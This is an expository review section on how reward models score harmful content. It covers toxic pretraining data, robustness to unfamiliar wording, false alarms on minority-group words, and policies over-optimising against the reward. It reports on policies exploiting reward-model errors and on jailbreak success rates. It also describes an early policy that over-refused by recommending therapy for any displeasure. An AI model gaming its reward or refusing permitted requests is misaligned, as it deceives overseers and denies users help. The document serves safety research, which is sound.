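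## Toxic text in the training of the underlying language model

A reward model is usually built on a language model already pretrained on billions of words, from which the developer has often filtered some of the abusive text. If filtering leaves the language model with poorer features for recognising harm, the reward model has to learn more from the labelled preference pairs. Almost all the evidence on this is indirect, because most of the studies vary the pretraining data and then measure a text generator, an image generator or a toxicity classifier rather than a reward model.

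### Filtering and toxicity classifiers

The closest analogue to reward-model training is fine-tuning a language model on human labels to recognise toxic text. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained models with 1.5 billion weights on filtered versions of C4, a large collection of web text. Their filters removed every document that Google's Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, scored above a chosen threshold, except for one inverse filter that removed the least toxic documents. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same labelled examples, so any systematic difference between the classifiers came from pretraining.

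| Pretraining text | Share of C4 kept | Recognising toxicity, two ordinary test sets | Recognising toxicity, two adversarial test sets | Change in toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic documents removed | 92% | 92.3 | 87.9 | +16% |
| Unfiltered | 100% | 91.2 | 86.6 | – |
| Moderate toxicity filter | 76% | 90.2 | 84.4 | −35% |
| Strictest toxicity filter | 61% | 89.8 | 78.9 | −52% |

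The strictest filter halved toxic generation but also made the models worse at recognising toxicity, even after they had been trained on labelled examples. Scores fell by nearly 8 points on the adversarial sets, which consist of hate speech written to fool classifiers, and by 1.4 points on the ordinary sets. On the Pile, a second pretraining dataset, the strictest filter lowered scores on the adversarial sets by about 3 points.

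The loss probably did not come from having less text. The strictest filter removed 39% of the text, but when Longpre and colleagues removed 54% of C4 with a filter for writing quality, their models became slightly better at recognising toxicity. The benefit of the inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents, is less certain, because two sets of results for unfiltered C4 differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test, about as much as the gains from that filter.

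"Toxic" here means whatever the filter flags, and filters give different results from the guard classifiers that developers use later. In the audit in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), for example, the pretraining filters kept an advertisement for cannabis sweets that two guard classifiers labelled unsafe and a third labelled controversial. A filtered pretraining set can therefore still contain text that a reward model should learn to penalise.

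### Separating toxicity from other features

Toxic text may help a classifier by giving toxicity a more distinct place in the network's internal representation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, start from the idea that a network has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions that encode different features must overlap. They define the entanglement of feature $i$ as its largest overlap with any other feature:

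$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} \left| v_i \cdot v_j \right|$$

Each $v$ is a vector of length one, so entanglement runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same line). In a toy network that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and adding examples of them reduced their entanglement.

Overlap between feature directions would matter to a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the direction for abuse overlaps by 0.8 with a direction for frank medical language. If training subtracts 3 points along the abuse direction and changes nothing else, a frank medical answer also loses 2.4 points. More preference pairs could teach the model to separate the two, but a developer would first have to notice the problem.

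To test the idea on language, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%. They then fitted a probe, a simple linear classifier, to the activations of each attention head to see how well it could pick out toxic sentences. This is close to training a reward model with a frozen network and a single new layer. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the one with none. The gain was clearer among the most accurate heads.

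They found much larger differences when they tried to make the models less toxic. The table gives Perspective API toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for continuations of prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups.

| 4chan share of pretraining text | No treatment | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Weak steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.4 | 39.3 | 38.9 | 36.3 |
| 10% | 49.5 | 37.6 | 27.5 | 16.3 |

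Steering shifts the activations of 30 selected attention heads away from the toxic direction while the model generates text. The model trained on 4chan text was initially more toxic than the one trained without it, but it was less toxic after every treatment. After DPO and supervised fine-tuning, scores were slightly worse with 20% toxic text than with 10%, so adding more didn't keep helping.

The DPO result is the most relevant to reward models because DPO fits preference pairs with the same kind of loss. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, yet they reduced toxicity by 22 points in the model trained with 10% 4chan text and by less than 3 points in the clean model. This supports the suggestion that pretrained features let a model learn to penalise abuse from ordinary preference labels. It provides little evidence about harmful assistance, since 4chan mostly supplies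 insults and the Perspective API measures only toxic language. Li and colleagues also ran a jailbreak attack with 200 harmful requests. Under strong steering, it succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan-trained model and 46% against the clean one, a difference that could be due to chance.

*IF-GUIDE* (2025) traces toxic behaviour to particular pieces of training text and suppresses their influence during training. The resulting generators are much less toxic, and the paper reports that they "inherently lack such toxic directions". That is good for a generator, but a reward model built on such a network might have to learn the missing directions from its preference labels.

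### Training only on the safest text

Too little exposure to toxic text may also make a generator less safe. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of it. They gave each model the same kind of safety training, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusals. Finally, they measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

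The attack success rate was 38.8% for the model pretrained on the raw text and 43.8% for the one pretrained only on text with a score of 0. Maini and colleagues explain the rise by saying that a model doesn't learn how to respond to unsafe patterns it has never seen. When they added harmful text rewritten to explain its risks, the rate fell to 33.6%. Dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered it to 25.1%, and educational articles about why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0%.

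The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Keeping only the safest text also removes information about history, medicine and crime, which may make a model less capable in general. The later additions expose the model to harmful content but also show it how to refuse. Before the mathematics training, all the models had attack success rates near zero, so the 5-point gap reflects how well refusals survive further training. That is only loosely related to how well a network can tell harmful responses from safe ones.

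In another experiment, Maini and colleagues kept harmful text in the pretraining data but scattered a warning tag through it. The model learned to predict the tag, so they could use the tag's probability to estimate whether the model's own output was becoming harmful. At each step of generation, they discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag. With this method and the other additions, the attack success rate fell to about 8%. It was about 30% when they taught the tag only during fine-tuning, which suggests that labels for harm may work better when introduced early in training.

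*Deep Ignorance* (2025) finds that filtering out text related to biological threats gives lasting protection against misuse of that knowledge, whereas filtering seems not to give lasting protection against toxicity or attempts to comply with harmful requests. A generator must have learned a dangerous procedure to explain it, but it can produce rude text with ordinary vocabulary. The missing knowledge could be a weakness in a reward model. If the underlying network hasn't learned which step in a set of laboratory instructions is dangerous, the reward model may score the instructions as ordinary technical help. None of these studies tested a reward model built on a network whose training data was filtered in this way.

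### Why exposure affects generators and judges differently

The clearest evidence that exposure to unsafe training data harms a generator comes from image models. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same text-to-image model on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, such as violent or sexual ones. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, nine in ten written to provoke unsafe output.

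| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe training images | All training images | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7.9 million | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 96,000 | 7.9 million | 20.6% |
| 1.2% | 12,100 | 1 million | 21.5% |
| 9.6% | 96,000 | 1 million | 26.2% |
| 9.6% | 829,000 (with duplicates) | 8.6 million | 26.4% |

The rate of unsafe outputs depended on the share of unsafe images in the training data and hardly on their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs in a dataset of 7.9 million images and 26.2% in a dataset of 1 million. With the share held at 1.2%, cutting the dataset from 7.9 million images to 1 million made no significant difference, although a set of only 100,000 gave a higher rate of 23.5%. Doubling the training time at a share of 0.6% also barely changed the rate.

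The model trained without flagged images still produced unsafe ones 16.6% of the time. When Friedrich and colleagues then discarded every training image that any of four classifiers flagged, the rate fell only to 13.6%. With harmless prompts, about 1% of each model's images were unsafe, whatever its training data.

A difference in refusal training can explain the apparent contradiction with the result of Maini and colleagues, in which removing harmful text made matters worse. The image models had no such training and drew what the prompt described. The language models had learned to refuse, which requires recognising that a request is harmful, so their score partly measures judgment. The 4chan experiment shows both effects, with more toxic output before treatment and less after it.

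The difference comes from the training objective. A language model in pretraining minimises $-\log p(\text{text})$, so each abusive document pushes it to make abuse more probable, and its outputs drift towards the proportions in its data. Friedrich and colleagues give the same explanation for why proportions matter in image models. A judge takes abusive text as input and learns to label or score it, not to write it. The precision of what it learns depends on the number of distinct labelled examples, as the standard-error formula for the harm weight showed. Their share of the data matters mainly when labels conflict.

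Bad answers that look good can be especially useful examples for a judge. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that training on plausible but wrong answers made language models much better at telling such answers from correct ones. However, its negative examples were labelled as wrong, unlike toxic text in pretraining, and they concerned correctness rather than harm.

### What reward models inherit

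*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* provides direct evidence on reward models, though it concerns general values rather than harm. In the study, reward models scored every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma gave its top scores to variations of "Love", while the one built on Llama favoured variations of "Freedom".

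The researchers then trained their own reward models on between 13,000 and 106,000 preference pairs. The gap between the Llama and Gemma versions was widest at the start and narrowed with training, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both at that point. These pairs weren't chosen to teach anything about love or freedom, so a dataset aimed at a particular bias might correct it with far fewer.

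The differences matched the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to the same words before any reward training. This complicates the case for toxic pretraining text. Training on more abuse may sharpen a network's representation of it, but it also makes the network more likely to write abuse, and a reward model built on that network might score abuse higher as a result. Well-labelled harmful pairs should reverse this effect. With few or no such pairs, toxic pretraining text could make the reward model either better or worse at scoring harmful responses. To settle the question, researchers could train reward models on identical preference data, starting from the Olmo models with different shares of 4chan text, and compare how they score harmful responses.

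### Keeping a judge's examples out of the policy's data

Harmful examples that help train a reward model can be risky if the policy also trains on them, even as examples of what to avoid. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (2023) demonstrates this with random passwords in Pythia-160M, a small language model. DPO training first made the model give 2,560 passwords a very low probability after the word "regular". The model then learned to produce 95% of them after the word "reverse". It sometimes produced the remaining 5% as well, although no training had rewarded it for doing so.

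The model nevertheless became more likely to produce the remaining passwords after "reverse". It had needed to memorise these passwords to avoid them, and it partly applied to them the new rule of repeating what it had learned to avoid. The effect was small. The average probability of each correct token rose from 3.8%, the level expected by chance, to about 4.3%, a relative increase of 13%. The effect was consistent over eight runs, but it appeared only in some Pythia models, and only when the researcher froze half of the network during the DPO stage.

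The experiment didn't use a reward model, so it doesn't show that harmful preference pairs make a reward model less reliable, or that a policy can learn their contents through the reward model's scores. With a separate reward model, the policy never trains on the rejected responses, whereas DPO trains it on them directly. The risk of a policy learning harmful content is also greatest for specific information it doesn't already have, such as a working recipe for a weapon, and smaller for insults it could already write. A developer who needs such a recipe as a rejected example can keep it in the reward model's data and leave it out of any pairs used for DPO.

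## Tests on harmful content unlike the training data

A reward model will have to score responses that no labeller saw, however well the developer chooses the harmful training examples. These responses may involve a new kind of harm, be in another language, use an odd format or disguised wording, or come from a different writer than the training responses did. Each of these differences can affect the scores differently, so a single accuracy figure for unfamiliar content is not very informative.

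Anthropic's early checks gave mixed results. In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that their reward model's scores separated harmful from harmless replies in a dialogue dataset collected elsewhere, though those dialogues may have contained much the same insults and threats as Anthropic's own data. The same team's reward model incorrectly scored a falsehood about American elections, which was a new kind of bad answer.

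### New kinds of harm

PKU-SafeRLHF's 19 categories of harm would allow a direct test. Researchers could train a reward model on 18 categories, measure its accuracy on the one left out, and repeat this for each category. A model trained on racist abuse would probably recognise religious abuse, but it might not recognise dangerous chemistry, which has little in common with abuse.

A harsher test leaves all safety data out of training. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested them on *RewardBench*'s safety pairs. With ordinary Bradley–Terry training, the model built on Gemma-2-9B was 69.3% accurate, the one built on Qwen2.5-7B was 68.0% accurate, and the one built on the smaller Gemma-2-2B was 50.2% accurate.

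The two larger models did much better than Tanwar and Atanasova's helpfulness-only models, which almost always scored a dangerous answer above a refusal. Size may explain part of the difference. The Gemma-2-9B reward model also started from a version already trained to follow instructions, which may have taught it something about refusing. But a reward model that gets three in ten safety pairs wrong still provides a poor signal for training a policy.

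These errors were not apparent from accuracy on familiar data. Srivastava and colleagues also trained a Gemma-2-9B reward model with their own method, Crome. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the ordinary model scored 74.6% and the Crome model 74.0%. On the safety pairs, they scored 69.3% and 84.1%. The theory of partial identifiability allows two reward models to perform similarly on familiar data but differently on other data.

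An experiment that leaves out all safety data can't show whether labels for one kind of harm help a reward model judge another kind. That question matters more to most developers, because they will have examples of some kinds of harm but not all.

### Other languages

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) measures how translation affects a reward model's accuracy and calibration. The researchers tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on pairs of summaries, with the source text as the prompt. They machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

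| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, while translating the prompts lowered it by only 2.0. If overconfidence accounts for all of the calibration error, the model's average confidence fell only from about 87% on the English pairs to about 86% on the pairs with translated responses. A policy trained on such scores would get a signal that was about as strong but wrong more often.

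To control the amount of change, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. When they changed a few words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence. When they changed many, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on the original text. The better calibration is weak evidence of reliability, because a model that guesses between two nonsensical responses and reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. The dangerous cases are responses that differ only somewhat from the training data, and the translated summaries behaved like these.

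Even completely random prompts did less damage than the researchers expected. A reward model may be able to score a summary partly on its fluency, without relying much on the source text. Giving the prompt so little weight would be a more serious problem when scoring harmful assistance, because the same explanation of how to open a lock may be fine for an apprentice locksmith but not for someone who has just described a planned burglary.

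These results are a weak guide to harmful text in other languages. Machine translation can blur the difference between two summaries, which would lower accuracy even for a model that processed French perfectly. Abuse also depends on slang and local history, so translated English insults would leave out much of the abuse people write in other languages. A good multilingual safety test would need harmful and harmless responses written by native speakers.

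LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the two scores alone. They computed

$$S = -\log\left(e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}\right)$$

which is high when both responses score low. A random pair with translated responses got a higher value than a random English pair 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For pairs with only the prompt translated, the figure was 63%. A threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly misclassified about 71% of the other.

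The Bradley–Terry loss gives no reason to expect this detector to work well, because $S$ depends on the overall level of the scores, which training doesn't fix. The detector could also misjudge harmful text, since two familiar insults should both score low, which would make them look unfamiliar, while a new, polished set of dangerous instructions might score high and look familiar.

### Format and disguised wording

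Changes that preserve a response's meaning can lower a reward model's accuracy as much as a new language can. The reWordBench test alters *RewardBench*'s pairs in 28 ways, such as adding quotation marks, paraphrasing or introducing typing errors. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from its published description. Their ordinary Gemma-2-9B reward model averaged 79.1% accuracy on the original pairs and 61.5% on the altered ones. These averages also cover chat and reasoning, so they don't show how much accuracy fell on harmful content.

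In *Safety in Batches?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested four open reward models on harmful requests and found that an unfamiliar prompt format narrowed the gap between the scores of safe and harmful answers in all four.

Poor spelling and padding can also distort scores. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) describe a user asking for help with a cyberattack on a bank. Two answers that complied scored 3.3 and 2.1, while a misspelled refusal scored −1.2. The two complying answers were the chosen and rejected responses in the training data, so the pair taught the model about degrees of harm but not that refusing was better than either. The misspellings may explain part of the refusal's low score. In another example, padding an answer about religious dress with extra clauses lowered its score from 4.6 to −15.4.

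Reward models can also give lower scores to a format that improves safety in a different way, when it is used in fine-tuning data. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the team that ran the 4chan experiment) rewrote the answers in harmless fine-tuning datasets as neatly itemised text. Language models fine-tuned on the rewritten answers were usually safer than those fine-tuned on the originals. For example, with one science dataset, the success rate of adversarial attacks on Llama-3 was 57.3% after training on the original answers and 32.2% after training on the rewritten ones. Yet five leading open reward models often scored the rewritten answers lower than the originals.

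A reward model learns which answer people prefer, not how training on that answer will change another model. Two harmless answers about physics can deserve similar scores and still have different effects as training data. The researchers conclude that these reward models are unreliable, but their finding is not evidence that the models fail to recognise harm. It is a good reason not to choose fine-tuning data by reward alone.

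### False alarms about minority groups

Reward models can also give low scores to harmless text that shares words with harmful text. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models with 2 billion to 27 billion weights, nine of them from the top 20 on *RewardBench*'s leaderboard in January 2025. They gave each model the prompt about the greatest thing ever, also used in the later study of inherited values, and had it score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer.

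In one reward model built on Gemma, a plain word for Black people ranked near the bottom of the list, among slurs and words for violent crimes. In a Llama-based model from the same developer, the word "homosexuals" ranked near the very bottom, mostly among fragments of code.

The name of any group would be an odd answer to the question, so a low score alone doesn't prove bias. Christian and colleagues therefore compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where people choose between pairs of things, people and ideas. The site's users ranked "Black people" around 203rd of about 7,500 entries, while the reward models ranked it around 6,591st on average. The site's users may not be representative, and the site showed them pictures that the models weren't given, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 6,000 places.

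The researchers suggest that harmlessness training may have caused the low scores, though they didn't test this. The toy model from the section on the training loss shows how it could happen. Add a feature $g$ for whether a response mentions a minority group, with its own weight $c$:

$$r = a\,h + b\,t + c\,g$$

If every rejected response insults a group and every chosen response is an equally helpful refusal that doesn't name the group, abuse and mention of the group always occur together. The labels therefore determine only the sum of their weights, $b + c$. If both weights start at zero, training changes them by the same amount. A fitted margin of 4 then gives $b = -2$ and $c = -2$, so a respectful sentence about the group loses 2 points.

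More insults of the same kind wouldn't correct the error, because the abuse and the mention of the group would still appear together. A developer would need pairs that differ in the mention but not in the abuse, such as two equally respectful answers, only one of which names the group. Refusals that name the group would also help, because both responses in the pair would then mention it and the label would affect only the weight on abuse.

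Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Sexual content is another subject often marked as bad in harmlessness data, and the reward models also ranked sexual topics far lower than people did. The site's users ranked "Human sexual activity" 45th, while the models ranked it around 5,913th. Hate-speech detectors have similarly raised false alarms on words such as "Muslim", which appear disproportionately in the hateful examples they are trained on.

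The underlying language models may also be responsible for the low scores. Christian and colleagues found that reward models with the same base gave more similar rankings, even after accounting for their leaderboard positions. Developers also publish too little about their training data for anyone to trace the low scores to particular examples. Tanwar and Atanasova's design could separate the causes. If harmlessness data cause the low scores, models trained on those data should score the names of minority groups lower than helpfulness-only models built on the same language model do.

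A search for one reward model's lowest-scoring short answers found "Jews" both when the question asked for the greatest thing ever and when it asked for the worst. A low score is right for the second question, because naming any group as the worst thing ever is hateful. A fixed penalty on the word would produce both results, but a reliable reward model should score the word by what it means as an answer to each question.

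The comparison with people also showed that the models are poor at telling bad answers apart. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order, their agreement with the human ranking was 0.19 among the 100 entries that people ranked highest and 0.08 among the 100 that they ranked lowest. Most of the models placed the Holocaust, which people ranked last, substantially higher.

Christian and colleagues suggest that developers may have caused this by asking labellers which response is better instead of which is worse. People may attend to different features when answering the two questions. The loss function can't be the reason, because a consistent labeller comparing two responses would produce the same label under either question. Researchers could look for the effect in red-teaming data, where workers pick the more harmful response.

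### Training on discovered failures

If a reward model fails on unfamiliar wording, a developer can find some of the failures and add them to the training data. Pathmanathan and Huang automate this in a method called REFORM. They take the 5% of training pairs that the reward model separates most confidently and generate new versions of both responses, using the reward model's scores to guide the generation. A useful version gets the wrong score but keeps the character of the original, so that a safe answer is still safe. They give each new version the label of the response it came from, then train a new reward model on the old and new pairs.

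Such pairs are efficient because a new version that gets the wrong score produces a large training update, whereas the confident pairs REFORM starts from no longer had much effect.

On HH-RLHF, REFORM increased the number of training pairs from 42,537 to 46,790. Pathmanathan and Huang then tested reward models built on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on text with padding, repetition, misspellings and unusual capital letters. On average, these changes lowered the accuracy of REFORM's models less than that of ordinary reward models, though REFORM did slightly worse with capital letters. REFORM also protected better on average than RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs built from answers to other questions and needed 340,296 pairs for the same dataset.

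Accuracy on unaltered text fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH-RLHF and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails, a safety dataset from the group behind PKU-SafeRLHF. Each test had 512 pairs, so the drops are only three and nine pairs and could easily be chance.

The researchers had to keep the original data in the training set. When they continued training an existing reward model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy on BeaverTails fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Penalizing changes to the network's internal representation raised this only to 52.3%. A developer who discovers a set of failures therefore can't fix the finished model by training it further on those failures alone, at least not with either of these methods.

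The robustness test is less demanding than it looks. The formula for the loss of accuracy changes only the preferred response, so the test measures whether a badly written safe answer still scores higher than a harmful one. It doesn't cover the more dangerous error, in which a disguised harmful answer scores higher than a safe one. The test changes were also not entirely new to the model, since the published examples of discovered failures already include misspellings, odd capitals and padding. Pathmanathan and Huang say that REFORM can't find every failure and doesn't make a reward model universally robust.

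Kim and colleagues tried a similar repair on a language model, training Llama-3.1-8B in two ways on 500 examples in the format that had narrowed the reward gap. Supervised fine-tuning, which showed the model only the ideal response, lowered the average attack success rate on one benchmark from 41.3% to 23.8%. DPO, which also used harmful responses as rejected examples, lowered it to 0.5%. The harmful requests in the test differed from those in training, so the repair worked on new content within the same format. The experiment trained policies, so it does not show whether 500 pairs would repair a reward model as well.

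### Training on targeted rewrites

Crome adds examples without searching for failures first. For each question and answer, a language model lists the qualities that should determine the answer's score, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites the answer to make one of these qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version is labeled as the chosen response and the worse version as the rejected one. This resembles collecting pairs that differ in only one feature, which lets training estimate that feature's weight separately from the others.

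Srivastava and colleagues also want the reward model to ignore features such as length and layout. They take two answers to one question, attach them to an unrelated question, and label the pair a tie. With $m$ for the margin, the loss on a tie is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\right]$$

This is smallest when the two scores are equal. If neither answer addresses the new question, the longer one shouldn't win for being longer. Finally, they discard most of the new pairs that an ordinary reward model already judges correctly and confidently.

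With Bradley–Terry training, Crome raised accuracy on *RewardBench*'s safety pairs from 69.3% to 84.1% for Gemma-2-9B, from 68.0% to 78.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 50.2% to 60.0% for Gemma-2-2B. The Gemma-2-9B figures are averages of three training runs, and the gain is much larger than the variation between runs. Gemma-2-9B's average on reWordBench rose from 61.5% to 69.8%.

These gains may not show that a reward model can learn to score harm without labelled harmful examples. Crome started from a general dataset, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, the language model that wrote the new answers, had safety training. When it made an answer worse, it may sometimes have made the answer more harmful, and the new pair would then carry a label for harm. The researchers got a similar result with Gemma-3-27B, a smaller, openly available model, but it also had safety training. They could test where the gain comes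 from by removing every new pair in which a guard classifier finds a difference in harm and training again.

In a dataset with a lot of toxic text, the tie labels could teach the reward model to ignore harm. A death threat and a paragraph about gardening are both irrelevant replies to a question about baking, but the death threat is worse. If that pair is labeled a tie, then $\Delta h = 0$ but $\Delta t \neq 0$, so the loss is smallest when the harm weight $b$ is zero. UltraFeedback probably contains few toxic answers, but a developer who used the same method on red-teaming data would have to leave out ties in which only one answer is harmful.

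### Selecting from many responses

All these tests compare responses that researchers collected without regard to their reward-model scores. Real use favours the highest-scoring responses, which may include rare ones that the model overrates. Suppose that one response in 1,000 contains a flaw that always earns the top score. A test with 500 responses has a 61% chance of containing no such response. If the model instead picks the highest-scoring of 32 responses to each prompt, about 3% of the chosen responses will have the flaw.

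Srivastava and colleagues tested their reward models under this kind of selection. Gemma-2-9B generated between 2 and 32 responses to each prompt in WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless requests. A reward model then picked one by comparing responses in pairs, instead of scoring each one separately. WildGuard, a guard classifier, judged whether the selected response was harmful and whether it was a refusal.

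| Responses to choose from | Harmful answers, ordinary model | Harmful answers, Crome | Needless refusals, ordinary model | Needless refusals, Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.2% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 36.4% | 6.3% | 7.0% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 39.4% | 5.8% | 6.0% |

The rate of harmful answers is a share of the responses to harmful requests, and the rate of needless refusals is a share of the responses to harmless ones. Crome's advantage grew from 0.6 to 2.7 percentage points as the number of responses to choose from increased, but both reward models also selected more harmful answers. If their choices were unrelated to harm, the rate would have stayed about the same, so on these prompts they favoured harmful answers overall. They also selected fewer needless refusals, which suggests a general preference for answering over refusing. That would be unsurprising in models trained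 mostly on comparisons of ordinary answers.

The Crome model in this experiment had scored 87.1% on *RewardBench*'s safety pairs. Those pairs are probably easier, because in many of them the refusal and the harmful answer come from different models, and a reward model may be able to separate them by style. In the selection test, the same language model wrote every candidate. Some candidates may have started with a warning and then given part of the dangerous information, and a reward model can easily give such an answer a high score as if it were careful and helpful.

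## What happens when a policy is trained against the reward

In the last section's selection test, choosing the best of 32 responses was enough to produce more harmful answers, and reinforcement learning searches much further. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF project on GPT-2, the reward model learned from at most 60,000 labelled samples, while the policy generated two million responses for it to score. A flaw too rare to appear in the labelled samples can therefore appear many times during training, and each high score makes the policy more likely to repeat it.

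Training a policy against the reward can lead to over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while the true quality of the responses stalls or falls. A fixed test may not reveal this risk, because its responses don't come from the trained policy.

### What the penalty limits

The Kullback–Leibler penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting point when its strength, $\beta$, is larger. Suppose the starting model writes a certain kind of harmful response once in a thousand times. With $\beta = 0.5$, the reward model would have to overrate that kind of response by about 3.5 points before the optimal policy wrote it half the time. With Anthropic's value of 0.001, an error of about 0.007 points is enough. Training in practice stops long before it reaches the optimal policy, so with such a small $\beta$, the length of training limits the policy's drift more than the penalty does. Bai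 and colleagues report that the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward.

The penalty also doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. It mainly keeps the text fluent, as an accident in the GPT-2 project showed. A code change reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty, so training maximised $-r - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. This favoured the lowest-scoring text that still read naturally. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon produced only that kind of text, even when the opening was innocent.

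The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only when it had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop a training run, as Toyota's workers can stop a production line. The accident came from a reversed sign, not a weak reward signal. Labellers had marked explicit text as very bad, so the reversed reward trained the policy to produce it.

### Two reward models from one dataset

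To look for over-optimisation without collecting new labels, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with both. Both scores should rise if a policy has really improved, but only the score from the model it was trained against should rise if it has exploited errors peculiar to that model.

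When both reward models had 52 billion weights, their scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the other did. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones, and policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-weight model.

The test can't detect an error that both reward models share, so Bai and colleagues don't consider it conclusive. Both halves of the data came from the same workers following the same instructions. If the workers overrated some kind of response in both halves, both scores rise and the policy appears to improve.

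They also found that, for much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. A small policy change of size $\varepsilon$ changes the reward in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and the divergence in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, which would explain the square root. Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes about four times the divergence, so later gains move the policy much further from the responses that people labelled.

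### Too much harmlessness

Over-optimisation can also make a policy too cautious. At an earlier stage of Anthropic's project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. These policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues compared the policy's scores with those of the responses in the training data. Its helpfulness scores were within the usual range, but its harmlessness scores were in the upper tail, where the reward model had seen few examples. They concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and probably under-optimised for helpfulness.

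The researchers blame their red-teaming data. Beyond the first turn, it showed the reward model what to avoid but never what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request looks like. A flat refusal was enough for a very good score. The researchers would have preferred a policy that acted like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it.

More data of the same kind would not have taught this. In the two-weight model, a refusal already has $t = 0$, so no answer can score better on harm. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. This changed how often the policy was trained on each kind of request, but not how the reward model scored refusals. For future data, they proposed asking workers to choose the best reply instead of the worst.

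### A safety judge as the reward

The opposite danger is that a policy keeps producing harmful responses because the reward doesn't detect them. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, measured how much of this harm remains after training. They used Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that a response to a given prompt is harmful, instead of training a reward model on preference pairs. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus that probability. On other prompts, it was one minus the probability that the response was a refusal.

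Developers who use such a judge often accept its confident verdicts and send the uncertain ones to a stronger model. Here, a verdict counted as confident if the probability of harm was below 7% or at least 93%. A harmful response that Jev rates below 7% therefore gets nearly the full reward, and no stronger judge reviews it. Lee and colleagues call this a confident miss.

Before any training, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 responses in WildGuardTest that people had labelled harmful, or 11.2%. It never confidently flagged a harmless response. Its calibration error was still only 1.4 percentage points, because the 30 mistakes were a small share of its confident verdicts. It gave about 1,300 of these, mostly on harmless responses, and only about 2% were wrong.

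Other judges made many of the same mistakes. Lee and colleagues set the thresholds of two guard classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, so that each sent as many responses to a stronger judge as Jev did. Llama-Guard-3 confidently missed 29 of the harmful responses, and WildGuard missed 33. Llama-Guard-3 shared 15 of Jev's 30 misses, and WildGuard shared 16. If Jev and Llama-Guard-3 made independent errors, they would share only about three.

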